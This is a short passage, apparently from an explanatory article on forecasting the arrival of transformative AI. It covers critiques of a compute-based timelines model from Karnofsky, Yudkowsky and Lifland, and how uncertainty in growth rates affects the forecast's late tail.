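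Karnofsky thought a stronger objection than Yudkowsky's was that the model barely accounts for the data and training environments a transformative system would need. One defender of the model answered that a company spending $10 billion on computation could spend another $1 billion employing 2,000 professionals for five years to produce them. A critic doubted that money would be enough, because researchers did not know what data would teach general abilities. Distributions over prices, budgets and algorithms don't cover this risk, so a forecaster has to add it as a new input or allow for it by judgement, as Lifland did.

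Uncertainty in the rates also matters more when the forecast is treated as a soft upper bound. Such a bound is useful only if the late tail is thin, and fixed rates distort that tail more than any other part of the forecast. In the example, allowing three possible rates raised the chance of missing 2060 from under 1% to 5%, and the chance would be higher still if the rates tended to fall short of expectations together. Karnofsky's defence of the model therefore depends on the correction that Hobbhahn and Barnett asked for.
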